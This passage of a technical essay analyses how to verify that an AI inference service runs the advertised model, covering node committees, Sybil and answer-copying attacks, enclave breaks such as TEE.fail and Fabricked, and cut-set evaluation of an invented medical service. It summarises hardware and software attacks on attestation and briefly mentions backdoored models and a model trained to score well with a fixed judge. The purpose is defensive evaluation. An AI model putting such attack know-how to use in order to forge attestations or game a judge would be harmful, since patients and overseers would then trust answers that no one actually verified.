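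Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. If every request gets a new committee of seven, the colluders have a better than even chance of capturing at least one committee in 21 requests. The provider must not control the draw, because it could then discard unfavourable committees and redraw until the colluders captured one.

### Fake identities and copied answers

The 20% in these calculations is a share of identities, and one person can own many. In a network with 80 honest nodes, an attacker with 20 identities controls 20% of the votes, and an attacker with 80 controls half. Using many identities to gain influence in this way is called a Sybil attack. Random selection doesn't protect against it because it treats all identities alike.

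*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network designed to make extra identities hard to obtain. Most systems do this with deposits or wasted computation, but this network requires each new node to answer test questions in the subjects it claims to know, and to work unpaid until it qualifies. This makes each identity harder to obtain, but one good machine can pass the tests for many identities in turn, unless they all have to answer at the same time.

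Fortytwo also gives more weight to nodes with a good reputation, measured as a running average of past accuracy. The new score is *α* times the old one plus (1 − *α*) times the latest accuracy. If *α* is 0.95, a node with a perfect score that gives one completely wrong answer drops only to 0.95. An attacker could therefore behave well for months and then cheat once when the gain is large enough.

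A node can cheat with less computation by waiting for another node's answer and submitting it as its own. Seven matching votes may then come from a single computation, and if the copied answer is wrong, every copy adds a vote for it.

The usual remedy is to commit first and reveal later:

1. Each node runs the model and publishes a hash of its answer, its own identity and a long random number.
2. When all the hashes are in, or a deadline passes, each node reveals its answer and random number.
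3. The system checks each answer against its hash, and then compares the answers within the tolerance.

The random number protects a short answer from guessing, as it does for a hashed prompt, and the identity stops a node from submitting another node's hash as its own. Larin and colleagues describe another way to hide the answers, which is to encrypt them so that nobody can decrypt them until enough nodes cooperate. This works even if a node disappears before revealing its answer, but a large enough group of colluding nodes could decrypt the answers early.

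Neither method stops nodes from sharing answers privately before they commit, which is also a weakness of opML's attention challenge. Honest machines with different GPUs rarely produce exactly the same activations, so identical ones would look suspicious, but copiers can hide the sharing by adding a little noise that stays within the tolerance.

### Agreement that an answer is good

Fortytwo's nodes vote on the quality of answers because they run different models and so can't check one another's computation. Each node answers the question, compares random pairs of the other nodes' answers, and writes 50 to 100 tokens of reasoning for each comparison. The network combines these comparisons using a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a strength. If two answers have strengths 3 and 1, a judge should prefer the first 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time.

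In the company's own tests, this ranking chose the right answer 85.90% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 68.69% for a majority vote among the same models. Larin and colleagues also report that misleading or irrelevant text in the prompt reduced accuracy by only 0.12%, compared with 6.20% for a single model. That is useful protection against bad prompts, but the tests don't measure what happens when nodes collude.

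A patient can't learn from such a vote whether the provider ran the advertised model. A node that secretly uses a cheaper model loses nothing if its answers still rank well. But ranking can catch errors that comparing computations never will. For example, a node with a different model may well rank a backdoored model's planted recommendation last.

Nodes can exploit this kind of vote too. Fortytwo doesn't let a node rank its own answer, but a person with two identities can use each to rank the other's answers highly. Larin and colleagues describe statistical checks for such patterns. A careful attacker could try to evade these checks by voting honestly most of the time.

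Proof-of-quality schemes use a small judge model instead of a vote. Larin and colleagues cite work in which judging took less than 1% of the computation needed to generate the answer, but say that such judges' ratings of complex answers match people's less than 70% of the time. A provider can also train a small model to score well with a fixed judge, as in the experiment in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*.

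### Bounds and measurements

The committee figures are exact probabilities if the draw is random and fair and the share of colluders is known. They hold however clever the colluders are. Nobody can observe the share of colluders directly, so the 3.3% figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the share is 20%.

Baser and colleagues prove a bound on missed detections for TensorCommitments. Suppose the provider has tampered with a layer that the checker picks with probability *p*. A fraction *ρ* of that layer's entries are wrong by more than the tolerance, and the checker samples *k* of them. The chance that the checker accepts is then at most

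1 − *p*[1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ],

plus a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. If *p* is 0.5, *ρ* is 0.01 and *k* is 100, the bound is 68%. More samples can't lower it below 50%, because half the time the checker doesn't look at that layer. If a provider cheats this way ten times and faces a fresh random check each time, the chance that it escapes every time is at most about 2%.

This bound is much weaker than the reported 96.02% detection rate, but it covers attacks that nobody has tried. It assumes an honest set-up and honest checkers. It also doesn't cover errors within the tolerance, so a provider that finds a harmful change that small can repeat it as often as it likes.

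The 96.02%, TOPLOC's 100% and the DiFR results were measured on particular models, machines and attacks. They are good evidence that these tests catch a provider that carelessly substitutes a cheaper model, which is probably the most common kind of cheating. They can't be used as error rates against an attacker who has studied the test, because he will choose attacks the experiments left out. Fortytwo's 85.90% measures how often the chosen answer was right, so it isn't a detection rate.

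## Whether the layers fail independently

If three checks each miss 1% of forgeries, together they miss only one in a million when they fail independently, but as many as 1% when the same attacks defeat all three. Engineers call an event that defeats several layers at once a common-cause failure.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, which is meant to make software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. This works very well if the programmers' mistakes are unrelated.

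*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

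Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

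About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so using two universities didn't help.

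Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. If so, multiplying the programs' failure rates underestimates how often they fail together, even if the programmers shared nothing but the task. Suppose every program handles the same 90% of inputs correctly and fails independently on a tenth of the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.1%, ten times the figure that multiplication gives, and three fail together 100 times as often as multiplication predicts.

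### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They said the task was small, the testing was too light, and the programs were classroom work written without a proper development process. They also said their own study at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not reported whether programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated often caused failures on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs could differ only a little. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs from four universities,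 developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also found that they did not fail independently.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, because the critics had not tested for independence. None of these studies settled whether professional teams would do better, but one participant with more than ten years' professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

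Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer in Knight and Leveson's data. A majority of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for one program. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about one input in a million. The 127 coincidences expected under independence, spread over the 351 possible pairs of programs, come to 0.36 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.

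### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI coding tools have made it easy to repeat the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models in total, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

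Voting still helped by removing isolated mistakes. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, so nearly all the remaining failures probably came from one shared mistake. Many of the programs drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

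In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

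These results apply most directly to a system that runs two zero-knowledge proof systems side by side, or two versions of the patient's checking software. An attacker would also succeed more often than the random tests suggest. In Knight and Leveson's data, about one input in 800 made several programs fail together, but an attacker who knew of one such input could submit it every time.

### One physical attack on two makers' enclaves

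Intel sells two kinds of enclave for servers. SGX protects a single program and TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects a whole virtual machine. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail that affects all three.

The attack in *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, requires physical access to the server. They report that earlier work had priced the equipment at about $170,000, but that a hobbyist can build it for less than $1,000. On Intel machines with up-to-date firmware, they extracted a key that let them sign false attestations for both SGX and TDX, because both rely on the same Intel component. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software running inside an enclave.

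Intel and AMD don't intend to fix this. Intel's official announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that such physical attacks are outside the scope of what its enclaves protect against. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigation, and that nobody was known to have used the attack outside research. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so these machines remain vulnerable to anyone with physical access to them. However, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

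SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked only on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap also cost less than $1,000 and let its discoverers forge SGX attestations. Intel and AMD gave the same response to both.

#### Why the GPU's attestation failed too

Large models run mostly on GPUs. NVIDIA's GPUs sign their own attestations with their own keys, but the GPU's enclave is not a layer independent of the main processor's enclave. Software on the main processor controls the GPU, and the client relies on the processor's enclave to show that this software is genuine and that the GPU evidence belongs to the same machine.

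Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's attestation, they could pass NVIDIA's check without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer while their own workload ran without any protection. If each attestation failed 1% of the time, both would fail together once in 10,000 times if the failures were independent, but once in 100 times if the GPU's attestation failed whenever the processor's did.

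### Attacks on one maker by software

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how researchers at ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP using only software. The attacker must control the host machine's software, including its boot firmware, as a cloud company does. Enclaves exist largely to protect customers from an attacker in this position. The attack let the researchers read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

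AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and published its advisory in April 2026, with firmware fixes for three generations of server processor. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's list, dates the fix for one of these generations to 15 December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a risk to integrity, but an attacker who can read the enclave's memory can also read the patient's prompt. The fix protects only the machines whose operators have installed it.

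Researchers published other attacks on AMD's enclaves in 2026. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that attackers who control the host's software can make AMD's security processor write values they choose. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) broke the integrity of SEV-SNP on machines that let each processor core run two tasks at once, a common setting. AMD says it has released mitigations for this flaw, which it rates as low or medium in severity, depending on the scoring system (*SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*).

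Fixes for two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, are still being rolled out. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that AMD released its part of both fixes in August 2026. AMD plans to send server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Operators must then install the firmware, so some machines may stay vulnerable into 2027.

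Software attacks also affect Intel's enclaves. *TDXRay* (2026) shows that a hostile host can work out what users typed into a language model inside TDX without reading any encrypted memory. Intel excludes such leaks from its threat model. DDRop, a hardware attack announced on 14 September 2026, breaks the memory protection of both Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

### How far mixing makers helps

Suppose a system accepts an answer only if an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave both attest it. Fabricked would break only the AMD enclave, so a forger would still have to break Intel's. If both enclaves were AMD's and had the flaw, the forger could use the same method on each. Using enclaves from different makers is therefore a good defence against errors in one company's firmware.

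Mixing makers helps less against TEE.fail. If the same $1,000 kit works on both makers' enclaves, attacking the second would mostly take more time, rather than add another $40,000, the invented price per enclave used above. Mixing makers also doesn't help against flaws in software that both makers' customers use. For example, the relay attacks on attested TLS worked on both Intel and AMD hardware. It also makes confidentiality worse, because a leak from either enclave exposes the prompt.

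A committee of enclaves from one manufacturer may be less secure than its size suggests. An attacker who has extracted one Intel attestation key can sign attestations for machines that have no protection. If the system doesn't check that attestations come from different processors, the attacker can use that one key to fill every seat on a committee of seven.

Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check where a machine is and accept only enclaves in secure data centres. An Intel scheme would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company whose blockchain uses enclaves. Operators have to opt in, and the tools were not yet available when he wrote the post.

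Such checks make a physical attack much harder, because armed guards and biometric locks protect the largest data centres. But the checks also favour machines owned by a few large companies, which makes the machines more likely to fail together. One dishonest employee with the right access, or one government order to the operator, could affect several members of a committee. A system can reduce this risk by requiring machines from several approved operators.

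### What proofs, committees and enclaves may share

Layers built on different principles can still depend on the same files, people and keys. The next table lists some of these shared dependencies and shows whether a failure in one could let a false answer past each check. A false answer here is any answer the advertised model would not have given.

| Shared component | Proof | Committee | Enclave |
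|---|---|---|---|
| Model file, altered before the commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler | If it also builds the circuit | If most nodes use it | Yes |
| Operator | No | If it runs most of the nodes | If it attacks the hardware |
| Data centre | No | If it houses most of the nodes | If an intruder reaches the hardware |
| Upgrade key | If it can replace the verifier | If it can replace the nodes' software | If it can approve a new program |
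| The patient's software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three checks refer to the same model file, which makes it easy to overlook. If somebody alters the weights before the provider publishes the commitment, all three will accept the result, as they would accept output from a backdoored model. Only comparing the weights with publicly released ones would reveal the change.

Suppose the compiler, which turns a description of the model into machine instructions, has a bug that drops a rarely used step. If the nodes all use this compiler, they make the same error and agree. If the designers also use it to produce the equations for the proof, the proof certifies the model without that step. The enclave's attestation is also valid, because it identifies the compiled program, not the one its authors intended.

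The operator and the data centre matter less for proofs than for consensus or enclaves. A company that runs the prover, the enclave and every node can make the nodes agree on a wrong answer and attack the enclave's chip, but it can't prove a false statement if the proof system is sound. It can still read the prompt and shut down all three layers at once. A fire or power cut in a shared data centre can also shut down all three.

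An upgrade key lets its holder install new software. Designers need some way to fix bugs, but if one key controls every component, a thief who steals it could replace the verifier, approve a malicious enclave program and update the nodes at the same time. If different people held separate keys, the thief would have to steal several. A delay before each upgrade takes effect, as in Buterin's scheme for rollups, gives others time to notice a malicious change.

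### How a small shared part changes the arithmetic

Suppose each of three layers fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from events that defeat all three at once. Such an event occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer's remaining failures, which have a probability of about 0.009, are independent of the other layers' failures.

If all three layers must accept an answer, a forger succeeds when a shared event occurs or when all three fail separately:

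0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

Without shared failures, the probability would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The shared tenth makes a forgery about 1,000 times more likely.

If any two of the three are enough, the two-of-three formula gives the chance that separate failures let a forgery through:

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012.

With independent failures it would be about 0.0003, so the shared tenth makes forgeries about four times more likely.

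| Share of failures that hit all three layers | All three must accept | Two of three must accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 810 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

If the layers fail independently, requiring all three makes forgeries about 300 times rarer than requiring any two. If even a tenth of failures are shared, it makes them only about 20% rarer. A designer might then prefer the two-of-three rule, because requiring all three still means the service goes down whenever any one layer does.

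Adding layers barely helps once most of the risk comes from failures the layers share. A fourth layer with the same 1% failure rate and the same shared events leaves the chance of a forgery at 0.001. Halving the number of shared events halves that chance, for example by moving one layer to a different compiler and upgrade key.

The software experiments give a rough idea of how large the shared part can be. Groups of three programs failed about 6% as often as single programs in Knight and Leveson's data, and about 34% as often in the data from Ron and colleagues. Dependence between programs caused nearly all of the groups' failures, so a shared part of a tenth is not an extreme assumption for separately written programs, though it may be too high for layers that work in different ways.

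### How different a proof and an enclave are

Defenders of combined systems can reply that Knight and Leveson's students all did the same job with the same tools, so their shared mistakes aren't surprising. A zero-knowledge proof depends on hash functions and equations that are hard to solve, while an enclave depends on a chip keeping a secret, so an attacker who extracts the secret is no closer to solving the equations.

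The attacks in this section support the reply on integrity. TEE.fail and Fabricked let an attacker forge attestations, but they wouldn't help him forge a proof, and a bug in a proof's circuit wouldn't help him get past an enclave. The share of failures common to proofs and enclaves may well be below a tenth.

The reply does not cover confidentiality, because a broken enclave exposes the prompt whatever the proof shows. It is also weaker for the ordinary software around the two mechanisms. Suppose the code that converts a prompt into tokens sometimes drops a decimal point, so that the model receives "25 mg" instead of "2.5 mg". If the proof and the enclave both use the converted prompt, both checks will pass even though the model answered the wrong question. The people who write the proof's circuit and the enclave's program may also work from the same description of the model and misread it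 in the same way.

### What data would test the reply

Counting joint failures in live systems would take too long. If two layers each fail in 1% of serious attacks and share a tenth of those failures, both fail in about one attack in 1,000. Researchers would need to see about 3,000 attacks without a joint failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. More reliable layers would require many more attacks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

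A more practical experiment would adapt Knight and Leveson's design. Several teams would each write a proof circuit for the same model, and several others would each write an enclave program for it. Researchers would run them all on the same million prompts, including some with deliberately false answers, and record every error. To save computation, they could check whether each circuit's equations hold without producing full proofs. If a circuit and an enclave program fail together much less often than two circuits do, the reply is right about software mistakes.

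This experiment wouldn't cover attacks on chips or key theft. For those, auditors could record which layers each flaw they find would defeat. If five of 50 flaws defeated more than one layer, the estimated share of such flaws would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. This estimate counts every flaw equally, although attackers will prefer the ones that defeat several layers.

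## How to evaluate a combined system without an overall proof

Evaluators rarely have a theorem that covers a whole service, or records of thousands of attacks on it. They can still work out which assumptions an attacker has to defeat and how hard that would be. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State separately each property that the service promises.
2. Name the attackers, with their access, budget and motive.
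3. List the assumptions behind each layer.
4. Find the cut sets for each attack. A cut set is a smallest set of assumptions whose joint failure lets the attack succeed.
5. Mark the assumptions that one event could defeat together.
6. Label each cut set. It is "closed by proof" if mathematics limits the attacker's chance to a stated figure, "priced" if the evaluators can estimate what the attack costs, and "open" if they can do neither.
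7. Test the combination and report the effort spent.

### An invented service

Suppose a service answers 10,000 medical questions a day, or 300,000 a month. Like *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, it relies on an enclave for speed and adds slower checks on a sample of the answers:

- An enclave decrypts each prompt, runs an open model and sends the answer to the patient. It signs hashes of the prompt and the answer, and posts them to a public log.
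- A lottery then picks 5% of the answers. Three companies re-run those prompts inside their own enclaves, and an answer fails if at least two of them get a different result.
- A separate draw picks 0.1% of the answers, and the provider's enclave must produce a zero-knowledge proof for each.
- The provider loses a $50,000 deposit if an answer fails either check.

All machines run the same integer version of the model, with a seed from the patient's software. Honest machines therefore always agree, and the committee and the proof both test the same statement. The patient reads her answer at once, and the checks follow within a day.

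### Three properties and three attackers

The claim that this service "is secure" is too broad to test, but an evaluator can test whether the answer the patient is reading came from the agreed model, whether the provider could falsify 1% of a month's answers without setting off an alarm, and whether anyone else can read her prompt.

Each claim has its own likely attacker. Someone who would gain $20,000 if one patient got a wrong answer might bribe a data centre technician for $5,000 (an invented figure). The provider might serve a cheaper model to save 0.08 cents per answer, or $240 a month if it does this for every answer. A data broker might pay $1 for each prompt.

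An attacker's access can matter more than their budget. The TEE.fail equipment costs less than $1,000 and works on the processors this service uses, but only for someone who can open the server, as the provider and the technician can. An outsider would have to get in through software, which may cost closer to the invented $40,000 used earlier.

### What each layer assumes

For the enclave, evaluators can start from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a threat analysis by a security company and an AI developer. It assumes that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave, and that the model's owner, the user and the company supplying the computers don't trust one another.

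Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into two kinds. Systemic risks come with the technology, such as a flaw in the chip or a stolen attestation key. Introduced risks come from the people who build the service. The division helps with planning because the builders can correct their own mistakes, but for a bad chip they can only watch for the vendor's fixes and install them.

Several of the introduced risks can defeat an enclave without any attack on the chip:

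- A thief takes over an administrator's account and edits the policy that determines who may use the decryption key.
- The operator starts the enclave in debug mode, which lets an attacker watch what it does.
- An intruder in the build environment adds malicious code to the program before the hardware measures it.
- An attacker runs an old version of the enclave that has a known flaw but can still obtain the key.

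The usual remedies replace one assumption with another. A model owner who worries about the cloud company's key service can run their own key server, but must then protect its keys and network connection and check attestations correctly. A key server inside the enclave keeps the keys there but is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

For the build environment, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a process that always turns the same source code into the same program, so that each party can build its own copy and compare. This enlarges the cut set, because an intruder who has corrupted one party's build must also corrupt everyone else's, or a tool they all use.

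The authors say that their paper is not a comprehensive security review. It also leaves out the connections between GPUs, so an evaluator of a large model, which usually needs several, has to add an assumption about them. For the invented service, a short list has ten assumptions:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Provider's chip | It keeps its memory and signing key secret |
| Enclave program | It contains no malicious code or exploitable flaw |
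| Key policy | Only the approved program can decrypt prompts |
| Committee | At least two of the three companies report honestly |
| Committee's chips | They keep their memory secret |
| Proof system | The cryptography is sound and the code is correct |
| Log | Everybody sees the same entries |
| Lottery | Nobody can predict or influence the draws |
| Upgrade key | Nobody misuses the key that installs new software |
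| Patient's software | It makes every check it should |

### Finding the cut sets

Research on attack trees uses almost the same idea as cut sets, but with steps the attacker takes in place of assumptions that fail. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) calls a successful attack minimal if no smaller part of it would succeed. A small example has two minimal attacks, one with a single step and one with two. Every other successful attack contains one of them, so a complete list of minimal attacks covers every way to succeed. According to *How hard can it be?* (2024), minimal attacks with few steps are the main threats.

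To find the cut sets, evaluators first check whether the failure of each assumption alone would let the attack succeed. They then check pairs that include none of the assumptions already found, and then groups of three. Ten assumptions give up to 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 questions for each attack, and most have obvious answers.

This exercise reveals a flaw in the invented service. A provider that has extracted its chip's signing key can sign two different answers to the same prompt, then send the false one to the patient and post the correct one to the log. The committee and the proof system check only the logged answer, so both approve it. The provider could falsify every answer for a month this way. The cut set for this attack contains only the provider's chip.

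The designer can easily fix this by having the patient's software look up her answer's hash in the log and show the answer only if the hash is there. The rest of this analysis assumes this change.

The next step is to look for single causes that could make several protections fail together. If the three companies all ran the provider's build of the program, one intruder in the build environment could falsify both an answer and the committee's confirmation of it. If their machines were in the provider's data centre, one technician could reach all four chips. If the provider ran the lottery, it could discard draws it didn't like. The table below assumes that the companies build their own copies and keep their machines elsewhere, and that an outside organisation runs the lottery.

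| Attack | Cut set | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify one answer | Provider's chip | Priced: $6,000, for a gain of $20,000 |
| Falsify one answer | Enclave program | Open |
| Falsify 1% of a month's answers | Provider's chip, committee, a lucky draw | Closed by proof: at most a 5% chance |
| Falsify 1% of a month's answers | Provider's chip, committee, a bug in the proof system | Open |
| Falsify 1% of a month's answers | Provider's chip, and either the log or the lottery | Open |
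| Read any prompt | Provider's chip | Priced: $1,000, for up to $300,000 a month |
| Read any prompt | Key policy or enclave program | Open |
| Read a rechecked prompt | Any one of the committee's chips | Priced: $1,000, for up to $15,000 a month |
| Any of these | Upgrade key or patient's software | Open |

The same layers give quite different results for the three properties. The protection of a single answer depends on the enclave, because the patient reads the answer before anybody checks it. The later checks have about a 5.1% chance of examining that answer, and any penalty falls on the provider, not on the technician or the person who paid him. A "priced" label is not reassuring here, because the attack costs less than it is worth to the attacker.

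The monthly claim is much stronger. A month has about 300,000 answers and 300 proofs. If 1% of the answers, or 3,000, are false, the chance that none of them is drawn for proof is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, even if the provider has broken its chip and bought the committee. But the other rows for that attack and the last row are still open. The designer could improve the last row by splitting the upgrade key among several people and delaying each upgrade.

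Secrecy is the weakest of the three, because the committee exposes prompts to more enclaves. If each enclave leaks 1% of the prompts it receives, independently of the others, a rechecked prompt has a 3.9% chance of leaking. The average over all prompts rises only from 1% to about 1.15%, but no check would detect the leak.

The table can also help decide where to spend money. If the patient's software waited for a proof before showing any answer about a dose, a forger would have to defeat both the proof system and the enclave. That would help the patient far more than proving randomly chosen answers.

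### "Three independent barriers"

*AZR* (Virani, 2026), a University of Colorado study, describes a design with the same three kinds of defence. The design scores each request by how much money is at stake, how trustworthy the machine is and how sensitive the data is. Low-risk requests get only an enclave. Medium-risk requests also get an optimistic check, and high-risk requests get a zero-knowledge proof as well.

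A false answer to a low-risk request passes with probability *p*, the chance that an attacker breaks the enclave. For a medium-risk request, Virani multiplies *p* by the chance that no challenger responds. With three independent challengers who are each online 99% of the time, that chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. She adds that the overall probability returns to *p* if the same attacker breaks the enclave and silences the challengers. This caveat is sensible, although a challenger can also be online without checking the answer.

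Elsewhere the study claims that "three independent barriers" prevent model substitution. The attestation contains the model's hash, the proof refers to the same hash, and a blockchain registry lists the approved hashes. Virani writes that to bypass all three, an attacker would have to break the hardware, find a hash collision and tamper with the registry.

The cut sets don't support this for low-risk requests, which have no proof. An attacker who can forge an attestation can copy the approved hash into it and pass the registry check. The hardware is therefore a cut set on its own, as Virani's own formula for this tier implies. For high-risk requests, the proof adds a barrier, but the user receives the enclave's provisional answer first. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof would follow about 48 minutes later, by the study's estimate.

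Virani acknowledges that she extrapolated the 7-billion-parameter proving times from a smaller model and hasn't built a complete prototype. The risk scorer got 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy, but she also acknowledges that the test can't show that the scores match real danger, because the policy that defined the scores also supplied the correct answers. Even on this test, the scorer sent 4.3% of high-risk requests to the medium tier.

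She also lists seven open problems, including attackers who manipulate their risk scores, models that change after registration, information that leaks through repeated queries, and coalitions that bribe challengers. An evaluator could copy most of these into the table of assumptions and label the resulting cut sets "open".

### Testing the combination

A test of the complete service can miss a useless layer, because another layer may be stopping every attack. Evaluators can check for this by disabling one layer at a time. They can do so without breaking a chip, by giving the testers a valid signing key, letting them control two of the three companies' replies, or making the proof check approve everything.

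Some of the results are predictable. The next table gives the chance of at least one alarm in a month, assuming the enclave is already broken and every working check catches every false answer it examines.

| False answers in the month | Committee and proofs work | Proofs only | Committee only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | Almost 100% |

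While the committee is honest, the proofs add almost nothing to the detection rate. They become important if somebody buys the committee, and then only against large-scale cheating.

If the service proved 5% of answers and dropped the committee, it would detect as much cheating as the committee does now, and no other company would see the prompts. At an invented price of 10 cents per proof, 500 proofs a day would cost $50. But the service would lose the protection against proof-system bugs that an honest committee provides for the answers it rechecks.

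The testers should also know the design, including the sampling rates, and be free to adapt. Testers who know the rates may falsify five valuable answers instead of 3,000, and the two checks together would miss all five about 77% of the time. A test that always uses the same large fraud would not reveal this.

The connections between layers need tests of their own, since the flaw with the two signatures was in none of the layers. Testers could try to:

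- replay an old attestation;
- delay a log entry until the lottery is over;
- find a prompt that the enclave and the proof system convert into different tokens;
- overload the proof system and see whether the service accepts answers without it;
- make the committee approve an answer that fails its proof, and see which verdict the service follows.

The evaluators then report each attack they found and what it required. The evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for assessing product security, has a good format for this. For each flaw, evaluators record the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, uses similar factors for attacks on hardware and also counts the sample devices the attacker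 needs.

### What a failed attack shows

Suppose a skilled team needs 1,000 hours on average to find a particular flaw, and every hour of work has the same chance of success. A team that stops after 200 hours has an 82% chance of missing it (*e*^(−200/1000)). An equally skilled attacker who can spend 3,000 hours has a 95% chance of finding it.

Under the same assumptions, a fruitless 200-hour test rules out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that take an average of less than 67 hours to find. It is even weaker evidence about an attacker with better equipment or an idea that the testers didn't have. The result is useful evidence about attackers who would make a similar effort, but it doesn't show that no attack exists.

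Common Criteria builds this limit into its verdicts. A product's security target, the document that defines what the evaluation covers, lists assurance requirements that fix the level of attacker in advance. Evaluators are not expected to test attacks beyond that level. If they find a harder attack, they list it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. A buyer therefore needs to know the level as well as the verdict.

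### Assurance cases

An assurance case collects the results of such an analysis in a form that others can challenge. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Engineers write similar documents for railways and nuclear plants, where nobody can prove the safety of the whole system either.

For the invented service, the monthly claim could be that if the provider falsifies at least 3,000 of 300,000 answers, there is at least a 95% chance of an alarm, even if it has broken its own enclave and bought the committee. The argument would run as follows:

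1. The patient's software shows only logged answers, so every false answer enters the draw.
2. The lottery picks each answer for a proof with a probability of 0.1%, and the provider can't influence it.
3. The provider can't produce a valid proof of a false answer.
4. At least one of the 3,000 answers is therefore picked with a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and its proof fails.

Each step needs different evidence. Testers can try to make the patient's software show an unlogged answer. Outsiders can compare the lottery's records with the published rules. The third step needs both a soundness theorem and a code review, because the theorem doesn't rule out a missing equation in the circuit. The fourth step is arithmetic. If the evidence for any step is wrong, the claim is unsupported, even if the rest of the evidence is good.

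A well-written case can still give false confidence. The people who write it usually want the claim to be true, and the argument looks just as complete when an assumption is missing. Before the repair, a case for this service might have skipped the first step without anybody noticing. Assigning a reviewer to try to refute the argument helps, as does recording what evidence would change the evaluators' minds.

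### How Common Criteria treats composed products

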